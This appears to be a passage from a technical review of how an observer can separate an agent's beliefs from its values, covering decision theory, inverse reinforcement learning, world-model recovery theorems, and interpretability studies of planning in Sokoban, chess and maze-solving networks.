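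The observer can sometimes detect the problem from the hiker's choices. If an apple is worth 3 to her in any weather, she will be indifferent between apple vouchers for the two kinds of day, although she prefers the hot-day voucher for water. Her preference between bets then depends on the prize, which violates one of Savage's conditions. But if she enjoys everything twice as much on hot days, her choices will meet all the conditions, and the theorem will give a hot day a probability of 2/3 when she thinks it is 1/2. The observer could ask her for a forecast, but would then have to assume that she wants to answer honestly.

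A successful fit is also weak evidence of what an agent has learned. Richens and colleagues point out that it may be possible to assign a specific world model and utility function even to a policy that picks its actions at random.

### Mixing probability and desirability

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), which uses mathematics by Ethan Bolker, does without the distinction between acts, states and outcomes. The agent ranks propositions by how welcome it would find the news that they were true. If X and Y can't both be true, the desirability D of learning that one of them is true is a weighted average:

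D(X or Y) = [ P(X) · D(X) + P(Y) · D(Y) ] / [ P(X) + P(Y) ].

In this framework, probabilities can change according to how good the outcomes are. Set the scale so that desirability averages 0 over all possibilities, and pick any number c small enough to keep 1 + c · D(X) positive. Then

P′(X) = P(X) · (1 + c · D(X)) and D′(X) = D(X) / (1 + c · D(X))

rank every proposition exactly as P and D do.

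Suppose a chess player assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 to a win, a draw and a loss, and desirabilities of 1, 0 and −1. With c = 0.5, the probabilities become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the desirabilities 0.67, 0 and −2. The original player expects an even match and dislikes losing as much as she likes winning. A player with the new numbers expects to win but dreads losing three times as much as she would enjoy winning. Both players would rank all news about the game in the same order, including partial news such as "you didn't lose". Such rankings determine unique probabilities only if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit.

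Wei Dai's *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* reports a similar observation by Vladimir Nesov that two probability functions can represent the same preferences as a probability function and a utility function. One way is to shift D so that it is always positive and use P(X) · D(X), suitably scaled, as the second probability function. Desirability is then proportional to the ratio of the second function to the first. Mixing the two functions produces new pairs that represent the same preferences, and the preferences don't determine which function in a pair is the belief.

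### Why minds might keep them apart anyway

Dai asks why people divide their preferences into beliefs and values. The answer matters because people usually think beliefs can be wrong in a way that values can't. Dai's example is Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should work out what an ideal humanity would want, partly by replacing people's false beliefs with true ones. Such an AI would have to distinguish the parts of a person's preferences it should correct from those it should respect.

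Several answers in the discussion under Dai's essay appeal to convenience. New evidence changes probabilities but leaves utilities alone, so an agent that stores a probability function and a utility function has only half as much to update as one that stores two probability functions. The division also makes information easier to share, because if two people start with similar probabilities and differ mainly in their utilities, one can tell the other a conclusion about the world without going through all the evidence. An agent can also use a value-free belief in many different plans.

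Other commenters doubt that the distinction between beliefs and values is fundamental. Suppose a dog barks, gets hurt and afterwards barks less. It may have learned that barking leads to pain, or it may have come to value barking less. If the experience only weakened the connections in its brain that trigger barking, neither description is better. An experiment like Adams and Dickinson's could provide some evidence. If the dog starts barking again as soon as it gets a painkiller, before it can learn that barking no longer hurts, it must have stored the expected pain separately from how much it minds pain.

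The arguments from convenience explain why evolution or an engineer might produce agents with separate beliefs and values. They don't help someone who has only a record of an agent's choices tell whether its beliefs and values are separate, because an agent that fuses them can make the same choices.

### Preferences written as predictions

*Active inference*, a theory from neuroscience, uses probabilities to represent preferences as well as beliefs. As Levine explains, the agent has a goal distribution g, which gives high probability to the observations it wants. The utility of an observation x is log g(x), so any bounded utility function over observations can be turned into a goal distribution. In Levine's example, a creature whose goal distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and puts on a coat.

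The agent picks the policy π with the lowest *expected free energy*:

F(π) = Σ over t of E[ −log g(xₜ) ] − Σ over t of I(zₜ; xₜ).

The first sum measures how surprising the agent's future observations would be if g were the truth. In the second, I is the information the agent expects to gain about the hidden state z from an observation x. Levine describes this term as a direct preference for learning, whereas an ordinary utility maximizer seeks information only when it expects to use it.

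At the original doors, scores of 10 for water, 5 for food and 0 for an empty room turn into goal probabilities of about 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005. The first sum is lower for the right door (5.0) than for the left (6.0), so on that basis the agent goes right, as an ordinary planner would. Its goal distribution gives water a probability of 99.3 per cent, but its world model gives a 50 per cent probability of water behind the right door. The agent stores these as two separate distributions, so using probabilities for both doesn't fuse its beliefs with its values.

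Some proponents of predictive processing hold that desires are just predictions. On this account, someone who reaches for a mug predicts that their hand is already there, and reflexes move the hand to make the prediction true. The brain has to give little weight to evidence that the hand is somewhere else, or it would correct the prediction instead of moving the hand. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, object that a single state can't be both a belief and a desire at once. People can watch their hand as it moves and adjust if something knocks it off course, so they must represent both where it is and where they want it to be.

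Yon and colleagues also point to addiction, in which a person may expect no pleasure from a drug and still feel compelled to take it. They accept that some levels of the brain's hierarchy may not distinguish beliefs from desires, but they don't accept that this is true of every level. An agent at the doors would have a similar problem if it used 0.993 as its estimate of the chance of water. To keep wanting water, it would have to ignore evidence that the water had run out.

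### Inferring a reward when the world is known

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the observer knows how the world works, sees the agent's policy, and tries to infer the reward function behind it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who formalized the problem in 2000, recognized that it usually has many solutions. For example, a reward of 0 everywhere makes every policy optimal.

Less trivial solutions can be just as hard to tell apart. In the version of the doors example with a pond, going left was worth 5.8 to an agent that cared only about food and water. Another agent might like the empty room with the back exit, scoring it 2.7, but score the water in the pond at only 7. For this agent, going left is also worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (2.7 + 0.9 × 7) = 5.8. In any problem, an observer can add a bonus for entering a state and subtract a matching amount for leaving it, allowing for the discount, without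 changing which policy is best.

A change in the environment can make the two agents act differently. Suppose someone bricks up the exit and lowers the chance of water behind the right door to 0.43. The right door is now worth 4.3 to both agents. The left door is worth 4 to the agent that doesn't care about the empty room, so it goes right, and 4.54 to the agent that likes the room, so it goes left. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier work showing that observations from several environments reduce the ambiguity in this way.

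The observer also has to assume a *behavioural model*, which describes how an agent's reward leads to its choices. A common one is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(β·Q). If β is 1, an agent with Q-values of 5 for going right and 4 for going left goes right 73 per cent of the time. An agent with β = 0.5 and Q-values that differ by 2 would go right just as often, so the observer can work out the strength of the preference from this frequency only if they already know β, which determines how noisy the agent's choices are.

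Skalse and Abate note that most methods for inferring preferences assume people discount the future at a constant rate and are neutral about risk, despite plenty of evidence against both assumptions. An observer who uses the wrong behavioural model may mistake impatience or fear of risk for a preference about outcomes.

### Why simplicity isn't enough

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proved that learning the behavioural model along with the reward can fail badly if we choose the simplest combination that fits. A planner p is any rule, good or bad, that turns a reward function R into a policy. The observer sees only the policy π = p(R) and wants to recover p and R.

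Suppose a man walks through the right-hand door because he wants water and knows he may find it there. He would do the same if he hated water and always chose the worst option by his own standards. If −p is the planner that acts as p would with the sign of every reward reversed, then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. The man could also be a perfect planner rewarded only for going through that door, or he could go through it by pure reflex and want nothing.

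These false explanations are about as simple as the true one. Adding a few instructions to the shortest computer program that describes the man's real planner and reward would make it run the planner on the reward and so produce his policy. A few more would turn that policy into a reflex with no reward, or into a reward for doing whatever the policy does. The program for each false explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than the program for the true one. It may be much shorter, because it can leave out how his biases differ from his preferences. A robot trying to help him would bring him water if it accepted one explanation and take it away if it accepted another.

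Armstrong and Mindermann point out that, unlike the usual ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, this one remains however many environments the observer sees. If both the planner and the reward are unknown, bricking up the exit doesn't help, because −p with −R will still produce the same policy as p with R in the new environment.

A helpful robot has to act on the man's reward and not just predict what he will do, so it matters which reward it infers, even when several fit his behavior equally well. Physicists also split what they observe, into laws and initial conditions, but those who only want predictions can use either of two theories whose predictions always match. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay that builds on the Occam's razor result, makes this point about two theories of gravity. This difference is a reply to the objection that the argument would cause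 just as much trouble for physics, where scientists appear to manage.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs some assumptions about what counts as a preference or a mistake, and can't derive them from behaviour alone. For instance, the observer might assume that a person who grimaces while drinking dislikes the drink.

### Using a known goal to find the world model

Another approach is to give the agent a goal and check that the agent is good at achieving it. Richens and colleagues picture the possibilities as a triangle with a world model, a goal and a policy at the corners. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a policy and a world model. Their theorem about agents that can handle many goals, mentioned earlier, covers the remaining case, deriving the world model from a policy and its goals.

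The proof relies on goals that offer the agent a choice. Suppose the agent can return to the doors as often as it likes, and an observer wants to measure the probability of food behind the left door, which is really 0.8. The observer gives the agent a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can ring a bell and then find food *at most* k times in its next 25 trips through the left door, or it can knock on the wall and then find food *more than* k times. Its first action commits it to one of these, and nothing it does later affects the odds. A capable agent therefore chooses the action that commits it to the more likely result.

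When k is 19, the chance of finding food at most k times is 0.38, so the agent should knock. When k is 20, the chance is 0.58, so it should ring. The observer raises k one step at a time, sees the agent switch at 20, and estimates the probability as 20/25 = 0.8. The agent doesn't have to be perfect for this to work. If it always succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent, it still has to switch at 20. If it succeeds only 60 per cent as often as the best agent, it could switch at 19, 20 or 21, which gives an estimate between 0.76 and 0.84.

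In general, let P be the true probability, m the number of attempts and δ the failure rate, so that the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as possible. If the agent switches at k*, then the chance of at least k* successes and the chance of at most k* successes must both be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). This keeps k* close to the average number of successes, mP. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can land far from its average,

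|k*/m − P| ≤ √( P(1 − P) / (m(1 − δ)) ).

A goal with m attempts has n = 2m + 1 steps, one for the opening signal and two for each attempt (reaching the right place, then getting the specified result). Substituting m = (n − 1)/2 gives the theorem's bound in the form stated earlier.

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0, the error is at most 0.1. The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state and doesn't act at random. It also assumes that the world has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and that the transition probabilities never change.

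The repeated attempts also limit the kind of ambiguity that misled the hiker's observer, because a preference of fixed strength affects the estimate less as the number of attempts grows. Suppose the agent values success by finding food often 1.5 times as much as success by finding it rarely. At k = 20 it will knock, because 1.5 × 0.42 is more than 0.58, and it won't switch until k = 21. The observer will estimate the probability as 0.84, mistaking a preference for a belief. With 2,500 trips instead of 25, the same preference delays the switch by only about five trips, which changes the estimate by 0.002.

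With 25 attempts per goal, measuring the whole world with 1,000 states and four actions would take about five questions for each of its 4 million transition probabilities, even if the observer halves the range of k with each question. The agent's first action answers each question, so the observer doesn't have to wait for the 25 trips.

Rare events are harder to recover. If an action has one chance in 1,000 of causing a disaster, an agent that treats that chance as 0 can still do very well at goals with 25 attempts. The error bound in this case is 0.006 even for a perfect agent, about six times the probability itself. The recovered model could therefore leave out the events that matter most for safety.

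### Testing the method on small worlds

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure on randomly generated worlds with 20 states and five actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration, with ten agents for each amount. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. Increasing the depth to 600 lowered these errors only to 0.155 and 0.031. Longer goals give a more precise estimate of what an agent has learned, but they can't correct for its limited experience.

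Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The method still recovered their transition models because they did well on average. But the agents had learned these models explicitly and planned with them. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a world model from behaviour alone when an agent has one. It doesn't show whether model-free training would produce one.

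The theorem also concerns the real world, not the agent's beliefs about it, because it requires the agent to succeed in reality. An agent that wrongly thought the left door had food half the time would make bad bets, so the guarantee wouldn't apply to it. Richens and colleagues note that one could instead assume the agent acts competently according to its own model. The same questions would then recover that model, including its mistakes. This version measures beliefs in the ordinary sense, but it assumes from the start that the agent has them.

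### Agents that care only about the next step

The theorem doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate results. Suppose a good agent, asked to find food on its next step, goes left. This shows that food is at least as likely on the left as on the right, but the chances could be 0.8 and 0.1, or 0.02 and 0.01. Richens and colleagues prove that such a policy puts no limit on any single transition probability. They use worlds where every action has the same transition probabilities, so every choice is optimal and any policy is compatible with any value of the probability.

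Long goals avoid this because the observer can compare the number of successes with a chosen number, k, which serves as a scale. Lotteries with known odds provide a similar scale for utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. A goal of only getting food on the next step provides no such scale.

### Agents that act at random or can't see everything

An agent can avoid revealing anything by choosing at random whether to ring or knock. It then succeeds half the time whatever k is. Since no agent can succeed more than 100% of the time, it always does at least half as well as the best possible agent. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes proves that randomness can't hide the transition probabilities if the agent's failure rate is below one-half, though the guarantee is weaker than for a deterministic agent. For P = 0.5,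 δ = 0.1 and 25 attempts, the error is at most 0.19, compared with 0.11 for a deterministic agent.

Cifuentes also reduces the range of goals the agent must master. Written out in full, the goal "find food at most 20 times in 25 trips" lists more than 33 million acceptable sequences. The improved proof needs only goals that combine two alternatives. Its error also shrinks faster as the goals get longer, in proportion to (log n)/n instead of 1/√n.

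*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the requirement that the agent do well at every goal with one that it do well on average. This works because a bad bet lowers the success rate more when the odds are clear. If the two options have chances of 0.9 and 0.1, an agent that picks the worse one with probability w loses a fraction 0.89w of the best possible success rate. With chances of 0.51 and 0.49, it loses only 0.04w. An agent with a low average loss therefore rarely gets the clear cases wrong, but it may still often get the close ones wrong.

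Hidden states cause a deeper problem. Different hidden worlds can produce the same observations in every test, so no observer can tell which one the agent is in. Nayebi proves instead that a capable agent has to remember differences in its past that call for clearly different bets about the future. For example, if the sound of running water makes it much more likely that there is water behind the right door, the agent has to remember whether it heard the sound. Nayebi adds that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

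### Predicting an agent in a changed world

Even an observer who knows an agent's goal and has seen the results of all its choices may be unable to predict what the agent will do when the world changes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments for a disease, where blood pressure also affects the outcome. The system knows that, in the patients it has seen, one treatment works 40 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent.

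Suppose doctors now use the system for patients who take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to the same level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree about everything in the original data. In the first, the treatment that used to work better will now work 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, so the system should keep choosing the same treatment. In the second, the treatment that used to work better will work only 40 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent, so the system should switch. We can't tell from the system's past behaviour which model it has learned.

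Behaviour can still rule out some choices. Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition for when an observer can be sure that an agent won't take a particular action after a change of this kind. This condition is easier to meet when the new situation was common in training. For example, if most of the original patients had already had the blood pressure that the drug produces, their outcomes would have provided a lot of evidence about what the system should expect.

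Competence at many goals wouldn't necessarily solve this problem. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent that knows how its actions change the state as a whole can handle every goal in its own world without knowing which features of a state cause which others. It needs that causal knowledge only if something interferes with a feature directly, as the second drug does with blood pressure. Levine describes an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that if agents stay competent under many such interventions, their choices determine a causal model of whatever affects their utility. But the observer again has to know the utility beforehand.

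### What the observer has to supply

All the methods for recovering a world model require the observer to know what the agent is trying to do. The procedure of Richens and colleagues also requires an agent that pursues the goals it is given, so that the observer can query it millions of times. The CoinRun agent doesn't take goals as input, so an observer could record all its movements but couldn't ask it to bet on where coins are. An agent that does accept goals might interpret them differently from the observer. If it counted salt water as water, its bets would reveal the probability of finding either fresh or salt water, and the observer would mistake this for the probability of finding fresh water.

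Even when everything works, the observer ends up with a list of probabilities compiled from the agent's answers. The information is decodable, but the agent may not use it to plan, and it may not be separable from the agent's goals. If food behind the left door becomes rarer, the observer can change 0.8 to 0.6 on the list without affecting the agent. To find out whether anything in the agent corresponds to that number, and whether changing it would alter the agent's plans, the observer has to run experiments on the network's activations.

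## Planning found inside networks trained without a world model

Researchers have run such experiments mostly on networks that play small puzzles and board games. Some of these networks work out a plan before they act, although nobody gave them a world model or a search procedure. But finding a plan inside a network doesn't show whether its beliefs and values can be separated.

### Sokoban and the DRC network

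In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. The player can't pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks on up to 900,000 generated levels, each with four boxes on a 10 by 10 board. The agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a little for every step.

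Their best network was a *deep repeated ConvLSTM*, or DRC. Its working memory is a stack of grids, called *channels*, laid out like the board, so every square has its own set of numbers. To update a square, the network combines the numbers on that square and its neighbours using small tables of weights, called *kernels*, which are the same everywhere on the board. The standard version has three layers and makes three passes through them, called *ticks*, before each move. The memory carries over from one move to the next, so the network can keep working on a plan while it acts.

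Guez and colleagues trained the DRC network using a policy-gradient method with a critic and no model of how boxes move. After a billion training steps, it solved 99 per cent of new levels. Another network, which simulates possible futures with a learned world model, solved 84 per cent.

A planner should also perform better when it has more time to compute before it acts. Guez and colleagues tested this by making trained networks stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The DRC networks then solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels, while a simpler recurrent network without the grid did not improve. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), an open replication, reports that the benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps. It then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network no longer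 needed extra time to solve the medium levels.

Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by behaviour and didn't look for a search inside the network. The benefit of waiting before acting is only indirect evidence of planning, because a collection of complicated heuristics might also need a few steps to settle on an action.

### Reading the plan and overwriting it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues studied the internals of a DRC network. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. This definition doesn't require an explicit world model or a separate reward function, so an agent can plan in this sense without being an explicit planner.

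To look for plans, Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would keep track of two things for every square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. In either case the answer can also be "never". They then trained *linear probes* to read these answers from the network's memory. For each possible answer k, a probe computes a score

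l_k = w_k · g,

where g is the list of 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square, and w_k is a list of weights that the probe learns. The answer with the highest score is the probe's prediction. These probes far outperformed similar ones that read the board directly, which suggests that the network had already worked out much of what it was going to do.

When the predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues saw these routes grow from tick to tick, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels the arrows first followed an obvious route that was blocked, then moved to a longer one that worked. Their main evidence for the second condition, evaluation, consists of examples like these.

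Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for five steps in each of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. The probes' predictions of the agent's later moves improved over those ticks, although the board hadn't changed. The researchers take this as a sign that the plans were getting better. The improvement alone could also mean that the network was settling on a plan, whether or not the plan was good. But across networks saved at different points in early training, how well the probes could read the plan correlated strongly with how many more levels the network solved when given extra ticks.

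To test the third condition, Bush and colleagues overwrote the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long route, then added the probe's weights for "never" to the network's memory of squares on the short route:

g ← g + w_never.

They also added the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Editing the last layer succeeded in 98.8 per cent of attempts for routes the agent walked and 80.6 per cent for routes along which it pushed a box. Adding random weights of similar size succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of attempts, respectively. The results behind the 27.8 per cent average varied widely, with a standard deviation of 38 points, so the box routes provide the cleaner comparison.

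The network therefore uses its plan to choose its moves. But a plan already combines facts with goals, so writing "never" on the short route could correspond to either a belief that the route is blocked or a dislike of it.

### How the network builds a path

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how the network produces its plan. They didn't need probes, because individual channels store future moves. In a *path channel* for pushing right, for example, a high number on a square means a box on that square will go right. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, which lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

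Taufeeque and colleagues classified 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels. When they erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, so that the network had to recompute them from the current board, the solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. The larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference, since erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the solve rate by 41.3 per cent.

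Path channels also gave better control than probes. Editing the channels for the agent's own path made it take a chosen alternative move in 53.2 per cent of attempts, compared with 20.7 per cent for edits based on a probe. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

Suppose a box is on square 0 of a corridor and its target is on square 5, so the agent has to push the box right from squares 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. In an idealized version of the procedure, one set of kernels detects the box and the target and puts a high number on squares 0 and 4 of the push-right channel. *Plan extension kernels* then spread these numbers one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. After one round the path covers squares 0, 1, 3 and 4, and after two it is complete. Weaker kernels connect one direction's channel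 to another's, so paths turn mainly when they can't continue straight.

The forward kernel for pushing right spreads activation to the right because that is where the box will go. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore describe the kernels as part of a transition model, which the network learned without being trained to predict the next state.

When a path runs into a wall, the network puts a negative number there. In a form of backtracking, the extension kernels spread this number back along the path, erasing the path until another route can take over. In one level, Taufeeque and colleagues forced the negative numbers near a wall to be positive, and the network then planned a route straight through the wall. They repeated the edit on cases from 512 levels in which a plan had weakened sharply next to a negative square. The edit prevented the weakening 85.1 per cent of the time in the long-term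 channels and 48.9 per cent in the short-term ones, where negative numbers also have other uses.

If two routes for a box remain, the network selects one through a *winner-takes-all* mechanism. The short-term channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square, so a slightly stronger direction soon eliminates the others. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the kernels connecting two directions, both routes stayed active. The winner-takes-all mechanism emerged after about 19 million of the network's 2 billion training steps. The team also found path channels, extension kernels and winner-takes-all connections in four more networks they trained from different random starting points.

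### A preference without a number

The numbers in the path channels resemble Q-values, because they indicate how good it is to push a box in a given direction from a given square. Positive numbers originate at targets and negative ones at walls, and the network picks the direction with the highest number. But each step in this version of the game reduces the reward by 0.1, so true Q-values would be lower at the start of a long path than at the start of a short one. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the numbers in the path channels don't reflect the length of the path.

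The network still usually takes the shorter path. Its kernels extend a plan by one square per operation, so a shorter path generally connects the box to the target first, and the winner-takes-all mechanism then removes the longer one. The preference for short paths therefore comes from these kernels, with no separate number for the penalty for each step.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level with one path of 13 squares and another of 7. They edited the network's starting memory so that both paths were already drawn except for two squares each. The network completed both and chose the longer one, which had reached the target with a stronger activation. When they left three squares missing from the long path and two from the short one, the network chose the short one. A planner that added up the penalties along each path would get at least 1.3 for the long one and 0.7 for the short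 one, and would choose the short one whichever it finished first. The test used a single hand-built level and an artificial starting memory. But in ordinary levels the shorter path nearly always connects first, so some intervention was necessary to separate the effect of length from the effect of connecting first.

Even in an ordinary computer program, a preference can be hidden in the procedure. Breadth-first search explores every square one step away, then every square two steps away, and so on. It finds the shortest path without storing a penalty for any step. If some steps later have larger penalties than others, a programmer has to replace it with a method that keeps track of them. The DRC network is similar, except that its engineers didn't choose its method and can't easily replace it.

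Suppose some squares become muddy, and crossing one now subtracts 2 points. An engineer could add this penalty to a planner's reward function and leave its model of the board alone. The DRC network has no entry for a square's penalty. The engineer could put negative numbers on the muddy squares in the path channels, but the network uses negative numbers for walls. If the numbers are negative enough, the network will probably erase any path through the mud, even when there is no other way to the target. Weakening the extension kernels wouldn't work either, because they also represent where a pushed box goes, and the network applies them to every square.

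Other parts of the network look easier to separate. The positions of the targets come from the observation, and several channels mainly represent them, so the network can plan for a new layout without retraining. The kernels that start paths beside targets are also distinct from the kernels that extend paths. An engineer might be able to make the network push boxes to another kind of object by changing only the kernels that start paths. If so, its beliefs about how boxes move would be separable from its choice of destination, but not from its preference for short routes.

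Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a *mesa-optimizer*, a term for a trained system that pursues goals through internal reasoning. Its goals differ slightly from the training reward, since it favours whichever valid path it completes first. This also affects longer computation. An ideal planner keeps the penalty for each step fixed however long it searches, whereas this network prefers short paths because they tend to be completed first, so it can choose a longer path that has a head start.

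### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine similar to AlphaZero. They switched off the engine's tree search, so the network chose each move in a single pass. The network is a transformer, like most language models, and it handles each of the 64 squares the way a language model handles a word.

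Jenner and colleagues tested for look-ahead on chess puzzles that favoured finding it. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept 22,500 that the network they were studying solved and a weaker one didn't. They then made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered the strong network's choice but had little effect on the weak one's. They copied activations from the changed position into the original one, one square at a time, to measure how much each square mattered.

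The square where the player's *next* move would end was unusually important. Replacing its activations in one of the later layers reduced the odds of the correct first move by enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. A probe could also identify the player's next move with 92 per cent accuracy. Jenner and colleagues found a component that carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, was enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less.

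Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis and found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves. It also processes more than one line of play, though its look-ahead behavior depends heavily on the position.

The chess network is a weaker example of planning without a world model than the DRC network is. Like AlphaZero's network, it learned to imitate a tree search that used the rules of chess as its world model.

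The network may find the right move and still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that the network would choose at each layer if the later layers did nothing. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer chose the correct move but the final output was different. In these "forgotten" puzzles the look-ahead still worked, and the later move still affected the probability of the correct first one, but the last layers favoured a safer move. About 87 per cent of the puzzles called for a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent the network replaced the solution with a quiet move.

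When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjustment gained 519 solutions but lost 129. They also ran the search that had supplied the network's training targets, and on average it gave 93.1 per cent of its visits to the correct move, so the network wasn't following its training objective when it chose safer moves.

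The bias towards safe play is hard to classify as either a belief or a value. AlphaZero's scores for a win, a draw and a loss do not favour quiet moves. Sacrifices probably lose in most similar positions, so training could have built that fact into the network as a tendency to avoid them. A planner would drop the tendency as soon as its search found a forced checkmate, but in Leela the tendency can override the look-ahead. In 97 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the network's own value estimate was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it chose.

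### Moving the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of Langosco and colleagues' agents, a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always near the top right-hand corner. When the cheese is somewhere else, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the corner. Using three distances, they could correctly predict where it would go in 82.4 per cent of mazes, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese, which a planner that only minimized steps would ignore, mattered even after they took the walking distance into account.

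About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels have high activations where the cheese is. Mini and colleagues replaced these activations with ones from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, and the mouse's most likely move at a fork changed in 40 per cent of cases. It changed in 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. They could also redirect the mouse by raising a single activation out of 32,768. This didn't work for every location, and moving the real cheese was more effective, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

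Mini and colleagues describe these channels as representations of a goal. But the channels normally register where the cheese is, so a false belief about its location would explain the behaviour equally well, as with the CoinRun agent. An edit that changed only the mouse's values would have to make the mouse avoid cheese, or prefer something else, while it still registered the cheese in the right place.

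A newer experiment is similarly ambiguous. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target*, a summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, describes an agent that has to collect blue, green and red keys, in that order, before it can reach a gem. In a test maze without locks, where any order would do, it still went for the blue key first 93 per cent of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key 94 per cent of the time, and it could still find its way around.

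The agent may have switched to the green key because the edit changed its estimate of its own progress, although the switch looks like a change of goal that leaves its knowledge of the maze intact. The network uses negative activations to mark regions it still has to visit, and these activations rise as it collects each object. Raising them all resembles a later stage of the game, when the blue key is already gone. Other caveats in the thesis are that large offsets push the network into states it never normally enters, and that the results come from one small network and one game.

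### Networks trained only to estimate value

The maze and Sokoban agents can see the whole board. An agent that can't see everything needs a belief about its current state, and training it only to predict reward may be enough to produce something like one. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) simulated tasks that other researchers had given to mice. A mouse smells an odour and gets a drink between 1.2 and 2.8 seconds later. In a second version, the drink doesn't arrive one time in ten, so as the seconds pass, an ideal observer becomes more confident that it isn't coming.

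Hennig and colleagues trained recurrent networks to estimate value from the sequence of odours and drinks. They compared the networks' activity with an ideal observer's beliefs, which assign a probability to each of 25 hidden states. A linear readout of the networks accounted for 61 per cent of the variation in these beliefs in the first version of the task and 67 per cent in the second, even though the networks had been trained to estimate only one number.

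The same readout from *untrained* networks accounted for 38 and 41 per cent. A large enough random network reacts to each odour and drink in so many ways that a readout can often reconstruct the beliefs, so decoding alone is weak evidence that a network has learned them. A better test was how long the network's activity took to return to its resting state. The ideal observer takes longer to return to rest after an odour, when a drink may still be coming, than after a drink. Every trained network showed the same difference, but the untrained ones did not.

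Networks with just two hidden units estimated value accurately but encoded much less of the ideal observer's beliefs than larger networks did. Encoding more of those beliefs did little to improve the value estimates. A network with limited capacity can thus reduce 25 probabilities to the few quantities that affect expected reward.

### Small worlds with fixed rules

Hennig and colleagues' networks only predict rewards and don't choose actions. The agents that do choose actions all play on small boards that they can see in full, and most of their networks have an internal layout that matches the board. This makes a plan easy to represent as a path of active squares, and easy for researchers to find. An agent negotiating a contract has no such grid. Language models also show internal signs of planning, for example when they write poetry.

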